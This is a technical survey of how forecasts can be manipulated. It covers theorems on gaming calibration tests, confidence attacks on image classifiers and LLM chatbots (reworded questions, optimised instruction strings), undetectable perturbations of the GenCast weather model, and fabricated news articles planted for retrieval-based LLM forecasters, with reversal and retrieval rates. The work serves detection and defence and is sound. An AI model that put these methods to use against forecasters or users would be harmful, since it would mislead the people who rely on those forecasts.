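Other tests based on the same information have the same weakness. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) considers any test that truthful forecasts are likely to pass. For each process that might generate the outcomes, a forecaster who knew the process could pass by reporting its true probabilities. A minimax theorem, a standard result about two-player games, then implies that a single randomized strategy is likely to pass whatever the process is.

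The result makes no assumption about how the events arise, but it does assume that the tester has a fixed, finite number of outcomes and sees only the forecasts actually made. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) recounts that Eran Shmaya extended the result to infinite sequences in 2008, so unlimited data alone would not help the tester. It also notes that these theorems prove that a winning strategy exists without showing how to build one.

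A tester who can demand more information can do better. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a test in which the forecaster must hand over a complete theory at the start, giving a probability for the next outcome after every possible history, including histories that never occur. The tester has a fixed list of possible histories and marks off a region around each one, made up of all histories that begin the same way for a long stretch. The stretches are long enough that the theory gives all the regions together very little probability. Roughly, the theory fails if the actual history falls inside these regions however small the tester makes them. A correct theory has zero probability of failing. An ignorant forecaster cannot protect itself by choosing a theory at random, because every theory it might choose has rejection regions around the same listed histories.

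The nonmanipulable test requires an unlimited amount of data. One version rejects bad theories after finitely many outcomes, but nobody can say in advance how many. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) prove in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that if correct theories are likely to pass a test, an ignorant forecaster can probably avoid rejection for any number of periods chosen in advance. Calling this test nonmanipulable means only that no strategy is safe against every possible sequence of outcomes, not that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail it.

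Assumptions about how events are generated do not always prevent an ignorant forecaster from passing a test. Sandroni and Shmaya study processes in which the order of outcomes carries no information, such as repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. With finite data, an ignorant forecaster can still pass any test based only on forecasts and outcomes. With infinite data, they construct a test of this kind that an ignorant forecaster cannot manipulate.

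In *You won't harm me if you fool me*, Echenique and Shmaya propose a test designed only to protect users from harmful false theories. The user starts with one theory and must decide whether to adopt a new one. A true theory always passes, and a false one passes only if adopting it would not do substantial harm compared with keeping the old theory. This guarantee depends on the user's original theory and the decisions they face. When people in a group start with different theories, some versions of the test lead them to collectively reject most theories, whether true or false, although other versions sort true from false correctly.

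### Twenty questions among a thousand

The theorems on passing calibration tests concern a forecaster that chooses its own reports, so they apply most directly to a dishonest operator or an intruder who controls what the system publishes. An outsider who plants articles or alters measurements can push a forecast up or down but usually cannot set it to an exact value such as 0.75. Outsiders also rarely know the true probabilities, so they cannot easily choose shifts that cancel out. An attack that pushes many forecasts in the same direction may well show up as poor calibration.

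But an outsider, unlike an ignorant forecaster, can hide altered forecasts among mostly honest ones. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster answers 1,000 questions, and an attacker moves 20 forecasts from 0.30 to 0.70, where they join 100 honest forecasts. On average, 76 of these 120 events happen (70 from the honest forecasts and 6 from the altered ones), a frequency of 0.633 rather than 0.70. Because the bin holds 12% of the questions, this gap of 0.067 adds only 0.008 to the ECE. Chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated forecaster an ECE of about 0.03 if its 1,000 forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins.

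| Questions checked, all with forecasts of 0.70 | Events expected | Events after attack, on average | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bin (120) | 84 | 76 | 1.6 |
| The 20 attacked and 40 honest | 42 | 34 | 2.3 |
| The 20 attacked | 14 | 6 | 3.9 |

A gap of 1.6 standard errors is unremarkable, and an evaluator who looked only at this bin would flag it a little over a third of the time. The attacked questions alone give a gap of 3.9 standard errors, which is hard to explain as luck, so even a rough guess at which questions to check helps an evaluator detect the attack.

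Correcting the forecasts for past errors does little here. Foster and Hart show that a simple procedure can remove most of the penalty for poor calibration as the outcomes come in. It replaces each forecast with how often the event happened after earlier forecasts of the same value. In this bin, the correction would eventually turn every 0.70 into 0.633. The attacked forecasts would still be far too high, and the 100 honest ones would now be too low. The total excess Brier penalty in the bin would fall only from 3.2 to about 2.7.

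An attacker with more control could restore perfect calibration by also lowering 40 forecasts from a correct 0.90 to 0.70. The bin would then hold 160 questions with an average true probability of 0.70. The attacker would have to alter three times as many forecasts and know which events had a true probability of 0.90.

### Calibration within subgroups

Multicalibration requires the observed frequency to be close to the forecast at every forecast value, both overall and within each subgroup on a list. If the 20 attacked questions formed a subgroup on the list, a multicalibration test would detect their gap of 0.40.

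Testing a subgroup is difficult because someone has to specify it before seeing the outcomes. About 44 of the 120 events in the bin do not happen, so anyone can pick 20 of those afterwards and make the forecasts look disastrous. Useful subgroups might be based on the attacker's likely methods or motives, such as questions on which the forecaster relied on a particular news outlet, or questions on which a particular company had money at stake.

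Testing many subgroups makes false alarms more likely. If 20 events each have a 70% chance of happening, as forecast, the chance that 6 or fewer happen is about 1 in 3,800. An evaluator who checks 1,000 separate subgroups of this size has a 23% chance of finding at least one such result by luck. A stricter standard for each subgroup reduces false alarms but makes a real attack harder to detect.

A forecaster that knows the test can also pass calibration checks on subgroups. Olszewski and Sandroni mention a test by Ehud Lehrer that compares average forecasts with observed frequencies on several subsequences of the data. An ignorant forecaster can pass this test by randomizing its forecasts.

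### Comparison with a second forecaster

An evaluator can use a second forecaster to find the subgroup of attacked questions. Suppose the second forecaster answers the same 1,000 questions without having read the planted material, and gives 0.30 to the 20 attacked questions and 0.70 to the 100 unattacked ones. If the evaluator groups questions by both forecasts, the group with 0.70 from the first forecaster and 0.30 from the second contains exactly the 20 attacked questions.

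*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) describes cross-calibration, a test by Feinberg and Stewart that checks the observed frequency of events for every combination of forecasts. A forecaster that reports the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. But two forecasters with ten possible values each produce 100 combinations, and many will contain too few questions to judge. Like any comparison with a rival, the test also fails if the same false articles have misled both forecasters.

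Kavaler and Smorodinsky propose a simpler comparison, the likelihood ratio. For each forecaster, they multiply the probabilities given to what happened, then rank the two forecasters by the ratio of the products. If 6 of the 20 attacked events happen and the forecasters agree on everything else, the ratio is (7/3)⁸, or nearly 880 to 1, in favour of the clean forecaster.

They prove that this comparison needs only a limited amount of data. If one forecaster reports the true probabilities, the test will, with high probability, have picked that forecaster after a certain number of periods in which the forecasters disagree substantially. That number depends on the confidence and the size of disagreement required, not on the forecasters or the process. No test of a single forecaster can have such a limit, because an ignorant forecaster can delay rejection for any length of time.

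In practice, a second forecaster will have errors of its own. Suppose the attacked forecaster is exactly right on the other 980 questions, all with true probabilities near 0.5, and the second is off by 0.05 on each. These errors add up, and the second forecaster's expected advantage shrinks from 880:1 to about 6:1. Grouping by both forecasts keeps the attacked questions separate from these errors. The likelihood ratio also measures only relative quality. In Kavaler and Smorodinsky's example of a fair coin, it would favour a forecaster who always says 60% over one who always says 10%, although both are wrong.

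### Testing as outcomes arrive

An evaluator who monitors a live system can turn the previous section's betting test into a sequential test of calibration by betting against every forecast of 0.70. If events occur at the bin of 120's frequency of 0.633, a sceptic who stakes the best amount for that frequency would need about 290 questions, on average, to multiply their money by 20. A sceptic who knows which questions were attacked, and bets only on those with the best stake for a frequency of 0.30, would need about 9.

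A long record of honest forecasts can also hide a new attack. If the forecaster had given 500 honest forecasts of 0.70 before the 20 attacked ones, the gap in the cumulative record would be only 0.8 standard errors. Testing recent forecasts separately avoids this dilution but leaves fewer questions in each test.

Jain and Perchet show how a forecaster could exploit a user who responds slowly to new evidence. In their game, the user sees one of two messages, "low" or "high", and gradually learns which action has worked best after each. The forecaster uses the messages honestly for the first half of the game, then swaps them. The user adjusts slowly because their running totals still reflect the honest period. The forecaster earns about 2.55 per period on average, compared with at most 2 under a calibration test.

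### Calibration measures that reward honesty

On a finite set of questions, a forecaster can get a lower ECE by giving the same probability to questions whose true probabilities differ. For example, if 50 questions have a true probability of 0.9 and another 50 have 0.6, a forecaster who reports these probabilities has two bins of 50, and chance produces an average ECE of about 0.045. A forecaster who answers 0.75 every time has a single bin of 100, where more of the random variation cancels out, so the average ECE is about 0.032. A lower ECE is better, so the less informative forecaster appears better calibrated.

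A truthful calibration measure gives a forecaster its best expected result for reporting the true probabilities, even on a small sample. Recent theoretical work has proposed such measures. They reduce the incentive to pool forecasts deliberately, which matters if developers select or train forecasters by their measured calibration. Like proper scoring rules, they do not protect against false beliefs that a forecaster reports honestly. They also share the basic limitation of calibration, because any measure that approaches zero for every calibrated forecaster must do so for the one that always says 0.75. An evaluator therefore also needs a Brier or log score to tell that forecaster apart from one that distinguishes 0.9 from 0.6.

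## Experiments that alter the inputs of classifiers, chatbots and weather models

Researchers first tested attacks on stated confidence with image classifiers. Every test picture has a known correct label, so the results can be scored immediately. Some of these attacks left accuracy unchanged but made the confidence almost meaningless. In later experiments on chatbots and a weather model, which are closer to forecasting, the attacks changed the answers as well as the confidence.

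### Confidence that changes while the answer stays the same

An image classifier assigns a probability to each possible label and outputs the most probable one. Its confidence is the probability of that label, and people use it to decide which outputs to trust. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes a classifier that labels about 95% of images correctly. If it gives no label for the 20% of images where its confidence is lowest, it labels 99.5% of the rest correctly.

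The attack makes tiny changes to the pixels of each picture that lower the classifier's confidence when its label is right and raise it when its label is wrong, without changing the label. Confidence then no longer reliably ranks right answers above wrong ones. In one example, a classifier became more confident when it mislabelled a pair of binoculars as a tank than when it correctly labelled a real tank. Under the strongest version of the attack, about 20% of the most confident answers from EfficientNet, a widely used classifier, were wrong. In the worst possible case, every wrong answer would have a higher confidence than every right one, and the AUROC for telling them apart would be 0.

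Galil and El-Yaniv imagine a lender that approves the applicants its model is most confident will repay. The lender monitors the model's accuracy for signs of tampering. An attacker could get the lender to approve many applicants who will default, without changing the model's accuracy enough to reveal the tampering.

The attacker does not need to know the model, because changes worked out on other classifiers also work on it. But the attacker must have each picture's correct label to decide whether to raise or lower the model's confidence. Nobody knows the outcome of a future event, so an attacker would have to guess the outcomes to use the same attack on a forecaster.

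Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested a wider set of attacks, also without changing any labels:

- The underconfidence attack pushes confidence as low as it can go before the label changes.
- The overconfidence attack pushes it towards 100%.
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones.
- The random confidence attack moves each answer towards a confidence drawn at random.

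Only the third requires the correct labels. The other three would be possible against forecasts of future events.

The attacks targeted two kinds of classifier, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and the Vision Transformer, using 500 pictures from each of two collections of everyday objects (CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101) and one of German traffic signs. The attacker could see the classifier's probabilities but not its inner workings, and could query it up to 1,000 times per picture. Half of the underconfidence attacks on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100 needed no more than about 43 queries.

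| Attack | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 91.6% | 0.052 |
| Underconfidence | 88.1% | 46.5% | 0.540 |
| Overconfidence | 88.1% | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 88.1% | 50.2% | 0.606 |
| Random confidence | 88.1% | 51.4% | 0.558 |

The ECE here compares confidence with accuracy. Obadinma and colleagues measured only calibration, but their figures put limits on the proper scores. In each bin, the mean squared error is at least the square of the mean error, so the Brier score cannot be lower than the square of the ECE. It was therefore at least 0.29 after the underconfidence attack and 0.37 after the maximum miscalibration attack. A classifier that stated 88.1% confidence for every picture would have scored 0.105.

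The overconfidence attack is easier to see in the log score. Average confidence was 99.6% and 11.9% of answers were wrong, so the log score must have been at least 0.39, which is worse than the 0.365 from stating 88.1% every time. Scores that compare probabilities with the correct labels therefore detected damage that accuracy could not.

Calibration error can also be misleading. The overconfidence attack lowered the ECE in four of the six pairings of classifier and image dataset. On Caltech-101, for example, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 96.6% but an average confidence of only 93.6%. The attack raised its average confidence to 99.2%, and the ECE improved from 0.035 to 0.028. The earlier calculation showed the same effect for a forecaster that was already underconfident.

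Attacks that leave the label unchanged are also harder to detect in the images. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors of altered images. One of them perfectly separated ordinary label-changing attacks on CIFAR-100 from clean images, with an AUROC of 1.00. Its AUROC fell to 0.71 for the underconfidence attack and to 0.52, barely better than guessing, for the overconfidence attack. The results varied a lot, though, and on traffic signs the same detector still had an AUROC of at least 0.95 for versions of the attacks that used full knowledge of the classifier.

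### The same attack on a yes/no forecast

The classifier results overstate how well the ECE would detect manipulation in forecasts of events. A classifier's confidence refers to whichever label it chose, so underconfidence on one label cannot cancel underconfidence on another, as it can when a forecaster always states the probability of "yes".

In a question set like the earlier one, half of the events have a true probability of 0.9 and half 0.1. An underconfidence attack moves the correct forecasts from 0.9 to 0.51 and from 0.1 to 0.49.

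| Long-run measure | Clean forecasts | Attacked forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ECE with five equal bins | 0 | 0 |
| ECE with ten equal bins | 0 | 0.39 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.242 |
| Log score | 0.325 | 0.677 |

With five bins, forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 share the middle bin. Half of the events in that bin happen, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated. With ten bins, the two values fall in separate bins and the error becomes obvious. The Brier and log scores get much worse regardless of the bins used.

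### Training against attacks, and guaranteed limits

The usual way to correct a classifier's confidence is temperature scaling, which adjusts all its confidences by one factor fitted to past results. It relies on new images resembling the old ones. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on unaltered images to 0.034, but the ECE reached 0.643 under the maximum miscalibration attack.

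Adversarial training does better. Developers attack the classifier while training it, so that it learns to answer correctly on altered pictures. Obadinma and colleagues compared several versions of this training with their own proposals.

| Defence (CIFAR-100) | Accuracy | Clean ECE | Attacked ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
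| Adversarial training on confidence attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Surprisingly, training on the attacks that shift confidence helped less than ordinary adversarial training. Three heavily defended models from a public leaderboard kept their ECE under attack between 0.21 and 0.25, but they classified fewer than 70% of pictures correctly, and their ECE was already between 0.14 and 0.19 without an attack. The drawbacks were smaller on traffic signs, where adversarial training cut ResNet-50's ECE under attack from 0.42 to 0.16 and lowered its accuracy by one percentage point.

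Obadinma and colleagues' compression scaling had the lowest ECE under attack in most of their tests. It moves every confidence into a narrow range near the top, on the assumption that an accurate classifier should be confident and that low confidence is probably caused by an attack. This is reasonable for a classifier that is right 88% of the time, but it would badly distort a forecaster's probabilities, since many questions about the future really do have a probability near 0.5.

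Averaging the outputs of two different classifiers, the Vision Transformer and ResNet-50, gave only partial protection. An underconfidence attack on the Vision Transformer lowered the combined model's average confidence from 92% to 71%.

Unlike these defences, certified methods offer guarantees against new attacks, within limits. One such method adds random noise to many copies of a picture and combines the classifier's answers. The spread of these answers gives a lower bound on the average confidence that holds for every alteration up to a given size. Obadinma and colleagues tested such bounds on 100 pictures and found them about the same for attacked pictures as for clean ones. However, the method used 100,000 noisy copies per picture, and its certified accuracy was only 59% to 76%, depending on the attack. In 2023, Emde and colleagues extended the idea to worst-case bounds on calibration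 error.

These guarantees cover small changes to numbers, such as the brightness of a pixel, so they suit measurements better than news. They don't cover the difference between a genuine article and a fabricated one, which may be an entirely new document.

### Chatbots that state their confidence in words

Users can ask a chatbot for an answer and a confidence, such as "B, 80%". Forecasting systems built on language models state probabilities in much the same way, so attacks on stated confidence are more relevant to these systems than attacks on image classifiers.

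Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the stated confidence of two models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. They used 200 questions from each of three sets: medical exam questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and yes/no questions that take several steps to work out. They asked for the confidence in four ways, from a bare answer to an average over several chains of reasoning.

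Their first group of attacks reworded the question while roughly preserving its meaning. One replaced words with synonyms, and another also swapped or deleted words. The attacker tried one rewording after another and watched the stated confidence. Averaged over both models, all the question sets and all four ways of asking, the results were:

| | Synonyms | Words replaced, swapped or deleted |
|---|---|---|
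| Average fall in confidence (points) | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Questions on which confidence fell | 29% | 43% |
| Average fall on those questions (points) | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Right answers that changed | 22% | 42% |
| Wrong answers that changed | 35% | 74% |

The attacks lowered confidence on a minority of questions, but on those, a confidence of 90% fell to roughly 70%. They were easier to notice than the attacks on classifiers. Under the second attack, answers changed about as often as confidence fell, so anyone who measured accuracy could have noticed. In a smaller test on two stronger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, average confidence fell by 4 to 7 points. All four models are far less capable than those of 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to how much the confidence of current models would change.

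Some of the measured fall in confidence may be due to chance. One of the four ways of asking averages several answers that vary randomly, so an attacker who tries ten wordings and keeps the one with the lowest confidence will usually find a fall with that method even if the wording makes no difference.

The second group of attacks added a string of words to the instructions that the chatbot follows for every question. The attacker searched for strings that lowered the chatbot's confidence on some questions, then used them on others. As a control, Obadinma and Zhu included a string of random words related to confidence.

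| Text added to the instructions | Llama-3-8B: fall in confidence (points) | Llama-3-8B: right answers changed | GPT-3.5: fall in confidence (points) | GPT-3.5: right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.3 | 45% | 0.8 | 6% |
| Optimised words | 10.3 | 56% | 1.6 | 7% |
| Optimised natural sentences | 3.4 | 7% | 6.7 | 7% |

The optimised strings lowered confidence more than random words did, in one setting by an average of 29.5 points. But random words changed 45% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers. Most of the answer changes under the optimised strings are therefore better evidence of the model's instability than of the attacker's skill. The random-word control plays the same role as the noise floor in forecasting experiments.

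Stated confidence also changed little when it should have. Obadinma and Zhu deleted the words of each question one by one, starting with the most important. Average confidence moved by less than 15 points even when most of the question was gone, although the answers changed more and more often. Confidence that barely reacts to such a loss carries little information, though it may look robust. Plain instructions to be more or less confident, however, caused very large shifts.

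The mitigations did little against the optimised natural sentences. Two altered each prompt before it reached Llama-3-8B: one paraphrased it, and the other made several randomly garbled copies. Depending on the setting, paraphrasing changed the stated confidence on 34% to 92% of unattacked questions, and the garbled copies changed it on 72% to 100%. Neither reliably restored the original confidence on attacked questions. Two filters meant to catch suspicious text missed most successful attacks in most settings.

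An attacker can query a public chatbot as many times as these attacks require. They may not get as many tries against a forecaster that searches the news, because they may be able to influence it only through published text.

### False storms and hidden storms

Imgrund and colleagues made small changes to the input of GenCast, a Google weather model that produces a range of possible forecasts from the current and previous states of the atmosphere. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. (Earlier attacks on forecasts for renewable energy, they note, assumed that the attacker could change the forecasts themselves or the records of past power generation.)

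GenCast represents the atmosphere at one moment with more than 5 million values at 65,160 grid points. The attacker could change these values all over the globe, but Imgrund and colleagues capped the added noise at 0.25% of the background error, which is the typical gap between a short-range forecast and the estimate that forecasters make after merging in new measurements. They chose this cap to represent control of one satellite out of about a hundred. Their headline figure of "less than 0.1%" of measurements refers to the size of the noise, not the share of readings altered.

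For the first test they drew 100 cities at random from the 1,000 most populous and picked a random time in 2022 for each. The attack tried to produce a false forecast of extreme wind, heat or rain there two days ahead. On average, noise of about 0.08% of the background error was enough for wind and heat, and less than 0.05% for rain. Cities far from the equator needed somewhat more. At the full 0.25%, the average effects on the forecast were enormous:

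- 30.7 metres per second more wind, averaged over 12 hours, which is comparable to the peak winds of a weak hurricane
- 24.6 °C more heat
- 221 mm more rain in 12 hours

These figures are for the middle one of five simulations. If the middle simulation shows an extreme event, at least three of the five do, so a forecaster who counted simulations would state a probability of at least 60%.

The second test hid real events, using data from two and a half days before each one peaked. For Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, the attacked forecast had no rain in the target region, and the steps leading up to it looked natural because the storm rained itself out over the ocean. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the attack moved the predicted landfall away from New Orleans. For the 2006 European heat wave, the attacked forecast predicted 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which is so cold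 that a human forecaster would surely question it. An attacker could avoid this by aiming for a normal temperature instead of the lowest possible one. These three chosen cases show that an attack can hide an event, but not how often it would work.

### Why a test for extra noise fails

Imgrund and colleagues asked whether a statistical test could detect the attack better than weather centres' existing checks, which catch implausible values and readings that are inconsistent with nearby ones. They assumed ideal conditions for the defender, in which all natural noise comes from the background error and the defender knows that error's exact, constant size. Any attack then increases the total variance, and a chi-square test checks whether the variance is higher than expected.

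For the smallest amount of noise that produced the false extreme in each city, the test's calculated detection rate was 3.07% for wind, 2.96% for heat and 0.20% for rain. But the test caught two older attack methods, which needed much more noise, at least 95% of the time in five of six cases.

Detection rates are low because the attack barely changes the total variance. Variance depends on the square of the noise's size, so noise 0.08% as large as the background error raises the variance by less than one part in a million. Chance alone moves the measured variance of 5 million independent values by about 600 parts in a million. A more sensitive threshold would not help much, because it would flag clean data almost as often as attacked data. A test of total noise also ignores how the changes are arranged, and the attack depends on that arrangement. A test that looks for changes with an unusually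 large effect on the forecast might still detect the attack.

Forecasters could also compare GenCast with a traditional physics-based model whenever GenCast predicts extreme weather. This check would miss an attack that hides a storm, because there would be no prediction to trigger the comparison. A disagreement between the models would not prove an attack either, since AI models sometimes predict real extremes earlier than traditional ones do.

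Such an attack would be harder to carry out in practice than in the experiment. The experiment's attacker changed the merged estimate directly, but a real attacker could change only its own satellite's readings before the merge. It would also have to keep up the deception as new forecasts came out. Without access to the model's parameters, it would have to learn by trial and error, and Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 tries against a model that runs every 12 hours would take about 500 days.

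### One false heat wave in a yearly score

Even a dramatic local error can disappear in the scores that weather forecasters use. For temperature, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) introduced earlier is

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at or below z, y is the actual temperature, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. The score has the same unit as the quantity itself. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20 °C. A forecast that is certain of 22 °C scores 2 °C, the same as its error. One that gives 18 °C and 22 °C equal chances scores 1 °C, because it admitted its uncertainty.

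This is a rough estimate, not a result from Imgrund and colleagues. Suppose an attack adds 24.6 °C to every simulation for one grid point at one time. The CRPS there rises by at most 24.6 °C. A model that issues a forecast every 12 hours receives about 47.6 million scores a year (730 forecasts at 65,160 grid points), so the yearly global average rises by at most about 0.0000005 °C. Evaluators usually weight grid points by area, which could multiply this rise by up to 1.6. If the false heat wave covered 500 grid points and lasted for four forecasts, the rise would still be only about 0.001 °C.

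Looking at one city helps less than one might expect, because a single false forecast of this size adds at most 0.034 °C to the city's yearly average score. That increase could easily be mistaken for the effect of a year that was unusually hard to forecast.

A score for the extreme event alone is far more sensitive. One example is the yes/no question of whether a city will reach a temperature that occurs there once a century. A forecaster who always answers 0 has a long-run average Brier score of 0.000014, since the event happens in one of 73,000 forecasts. One false alarm with a probability of 0.6 raises that year's average to about 0.0005, which is 36 times the long-run average. Hiding a real event is harder to detect even with this score, because the attacked forecast scores no worse than always answering 0, and missing a once-a-century heat wave looks like an ordinary failure.

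## Experiments that plant false news for AI forecasters to read

Two studies from late 2026 measured the effect of adding fabricated articles to the news that an AI forecaster searches. In both, a single article could move more than half of the opposing forecasts to the attacker's side if the forecaster found it, and systems that searched widely nearly always found it.

### Small models and a large archive

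Lu and Zhang drew 500 settled questions from ForecastBench, all originally from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Their forecasters searched a public collection of 17.4 million English-language news articles from about 10,600 publishers. For each question, they could see only articles a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date. Lu and Zhang used the crawler's dates to keep out later news because the articles' own dates, which ran from 1995 to 2029, were unreliable.

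All three forecasters followed the design of Halawi and colleagues, with small changes. Two used the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, one with standard settings and the other with stricter ones. The third used Hermes-3, an 8-billion-parameter model from a different family. A language model wrote news-style articles that supported one answer without mentioning the question. Lu and Zhang added these articles to the archive and let each forecaster search as usual.

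They also ran a control with five invented articles that covered the topic without taking a side. The control matters because almost any coverage of an event raises these small models' forecasts that it will happen. The average forecast was 0.20 when the search supplied no articles and 0.46 when it supplied three to five, although only 15% of the events happened.

The table shows the effect of five planted articles per question. Positive shifts are towards the attacker's side.

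| Forecaster | Attacker wants | Shift | Shift net of control | Reversal rate | Reversal rate in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard | yes | 0.215 | 0.179 | 74% | 30% |
| Qwen, standard | no | 0.097 | 0.133 | 62% | 17% |
| Qwen, strict | yes | 0.290 | 0.221 | 77% | 23% |
| Qwen, strict | no | 0.077 | 0.147 | 65% | 24% |
| Hermes | yes | 0.157 | 0.127 | 76% | 32% |

For attacks toward "no", the net shift is larger than the raw one because neutral articles raised the forecasts, and the attack had to offset that rise. When the attacker always pushed against the clean forecast, the net shifts were 0.20 for the standard Qwen forecaster and 0.23 for the strict one. Two clean runs typically differ by 0.06, so shifts of 0.13 to 0.23 in a consistent direction are much larger than chance would explain.

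The control was not always neutral. The sample control article about Tether reported subpoenas from two regulators and a past shortfall of nearly $1 billion, so subtracting its effect probably also removes some of the effect of invented bad news. On the other hand, some of the attack articles were blatant. One reported that Tether had filed for bankruptcy, and anyone who believed that would be right to consider insolvency almost certain.

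Lu and Zhang also varied the number of articles, using the standard Qwen forecaster and an attacker who wanted "yes". One article reversed 56% of the opposing forecasts and shifted the average by 0.13. Three reversed 70%, and ten reversed 89% and shifted the average by 0.27. These figures don't subtract the effect of the control, in which five neutral articles reversed 30%, so at least 26 of the 56 percentage points probably come from what the single article claimed. This forecaster was also easy to push across 0.5 because its clean forecasts averaged 0.49, whereas one that started at 0.1 would need a much larger push.

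The planted articles had a larger effect when they ranked higher in the search results. The shift averaged 0.26 when one ranked first, 0.08 when the best ranked between 7th and 20th, and about zero when the search returned none. The relevance filter rated planted articles 5.8 out of 6 on average, against 3.4 for genuine articles.

This explains much of why the better-calibrated forecaster moved more. The strict version of Qwen had a clean ECE of 0.24, against 0.34 for the standard version, and its clean forecasts also had better Brier scores. The strict version accepted only articles rated 5 or higher and kept at most five of them, while the standard version accepted a rating of 4 and kept up to ten. The higher threshold removed many genuine articles and few planted ones. After an attack with five articles, planted ones made up 3.7 of the 5 documents that the strict version kept, compared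 with 4.1 of 10 for the standard version. In the standard version, shifts averaged 0.39 on questions where planted articles made up at least three quarters of the documents.

The strict version also had different instructions, and the experiment did not separate their effect from the filter's. The model was instructed to stay near the base rate unless reports described "concrete, confirmed developments". A model that follows this instruction will ignore vague speculation, which improves its clean forecasts, but a fabricated article can describe false developments as concrete and confirmed. The strict version also started lower, at 0.39 on average, so its forecasts had more room to rise.

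Publisher labels made almost no difference. Lu and Zhang attributed the same articles to major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets most common in the archive, and the shifts were 0.215, 0.212 and 0.214 respectively. Attacks had less effect on Metaculus questions than on Polymarket questions (net shifts of 0.125 and 0.193). Metaculus questions tend to cover longer periods and have more detailed rules for deciding the outcome, though the sample included only 57 of them.

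### More capable models

Zhang and Stadie tested five much more capable models. They used GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash in every experiment, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20 in only some. The 183 stock questions mostly asked for a company's percentage return over one or five days, or for the difference between two companies' returns. The 308 prediction-market questions were yes/no and covered sports, politics and economic data. For every question, Zhang and Stadie chose in advance which way the attacker would try to push the forecast. On prediction-market questions, this was usually toward the outcome that traders considered less likely.

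Each attack used one fabricated news report. For stocks, the report described an invented event, such as a fine or a contract, without predicting the price. For market questions, it could include figures and quotes from invented sources but could not state the outcome.

Zhang and Stadie used two protocols to separate what a system does with a false article from whether it finds one. In the first, they placed the article at the top of the model's input, followed by four genuine passages. In the second, they added it to the archive and let the system search normally.

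When the article was already in the input, 82% of opposing stock forecasts reversed from a predicted rise to a predicted fall or vice versa, and 74% of opposing forecasts on market questions crossed 0.5. Reversal rates for individual models ranged from 75% to 97% on stocks and from 73% to 77% on market questions.

These rates are far higher than random variation would produce. When Zhang and Stadie ran the stock forecasts twice with no attack, 17% of the opposing ones reversed. Market forecasts reversed in 5% of cases when the article was in the archive but the search did not return it. The stock figure is higher partly because many clean stock forecasts were close to zero, where a small random change can reverse the sign. But one article still reversed 76% of the opposing stock forecasts that were large enough for a user to act on.

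Another control put a genuine article, which the system had not already retrieved, in the same position at the top of the input. With a genuine article, no attacker is trying to push the forecast in a particular direction, so the comparison uses the share of decisions that changed at all.

| Article placed in the input | Stock decisions changed | Market decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 64% | 52% |
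| Genuine | 22% | 17% |

On stocks, the fabricated article also moved the predicted return by a median of 1.0 percentage point, compared with 0.2 for the genuine one. So adding a document is not enough to explain the effect. But this control does not compare false news with equally dramatic true news. A genuine report of a multibillion-dollar fine might well move the forecast just as far, and it should. The model's mistake is accepting the false report as true, and its reasoning from that report may be sensible.

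Before the experiment, Zhang and Stadie also screened the stock articles, keeping only those that moved another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in the intended direction. The 82% rate therefore describes articles that had already worked on one model. Zhang and Stadie did not require this for the market questions, where the rate was 74%, so the screening probably does not explain most of the effect.

The attack reversed 88% of opposing forecasts about politics and 83% about economics, but only 51% about sports. This may be because a report about a player or a team has a limited effect on the odds of a match, while a report about a government decision can almost settle the question.

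The effect was also weaker for longer-range forecasts. In a separate set of stock questions from ForecastBench, one article reversed 72% of the seven-day forecasts that opposed it and 54% of the 30-day forecasts that did. This fits the weaker result on Metaculus questions, and it makes sense for stock returns, since more can happen in a month to outweigh one piece of news.

### Why wide searches find the planted article

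These rates apply once a system has read the article. To see how often systems would find it, Zhang and Stadie tested several designs that search once, along with their own versions of two leading forecasting systems. AIA Forecaster has ten agents that each run up to six searches. xAI's ForecastBench entry, here called the Grok system, makes eight independent forecasts with up to six searches each.

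Each single-search forecaster read only about five passages per question, so the planted article had to compete with every genuine passage about the same company. Four of the five single-search designs found it in 2% to 4% of stock runs. The fifth combined keyword matching with a search by meaning, then used another model to reorder the results. It found the article in 15% of runs on all stock questions, and in 17% on the 60 questions that the two leading systems also answered. Those systems found it in 88% and 90% of their runs.

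The difference comes from the number and variety of searches. If one search has a 17% chance of finding an article, ten independent searches have about an 84% chance of finding it at least once. Real searches overlap, but each agent runs several and chooses its own wording. One may look up a company's earnings, another its competitors and a third the wider economy. An article that one query misses may therefore rank highly for another.

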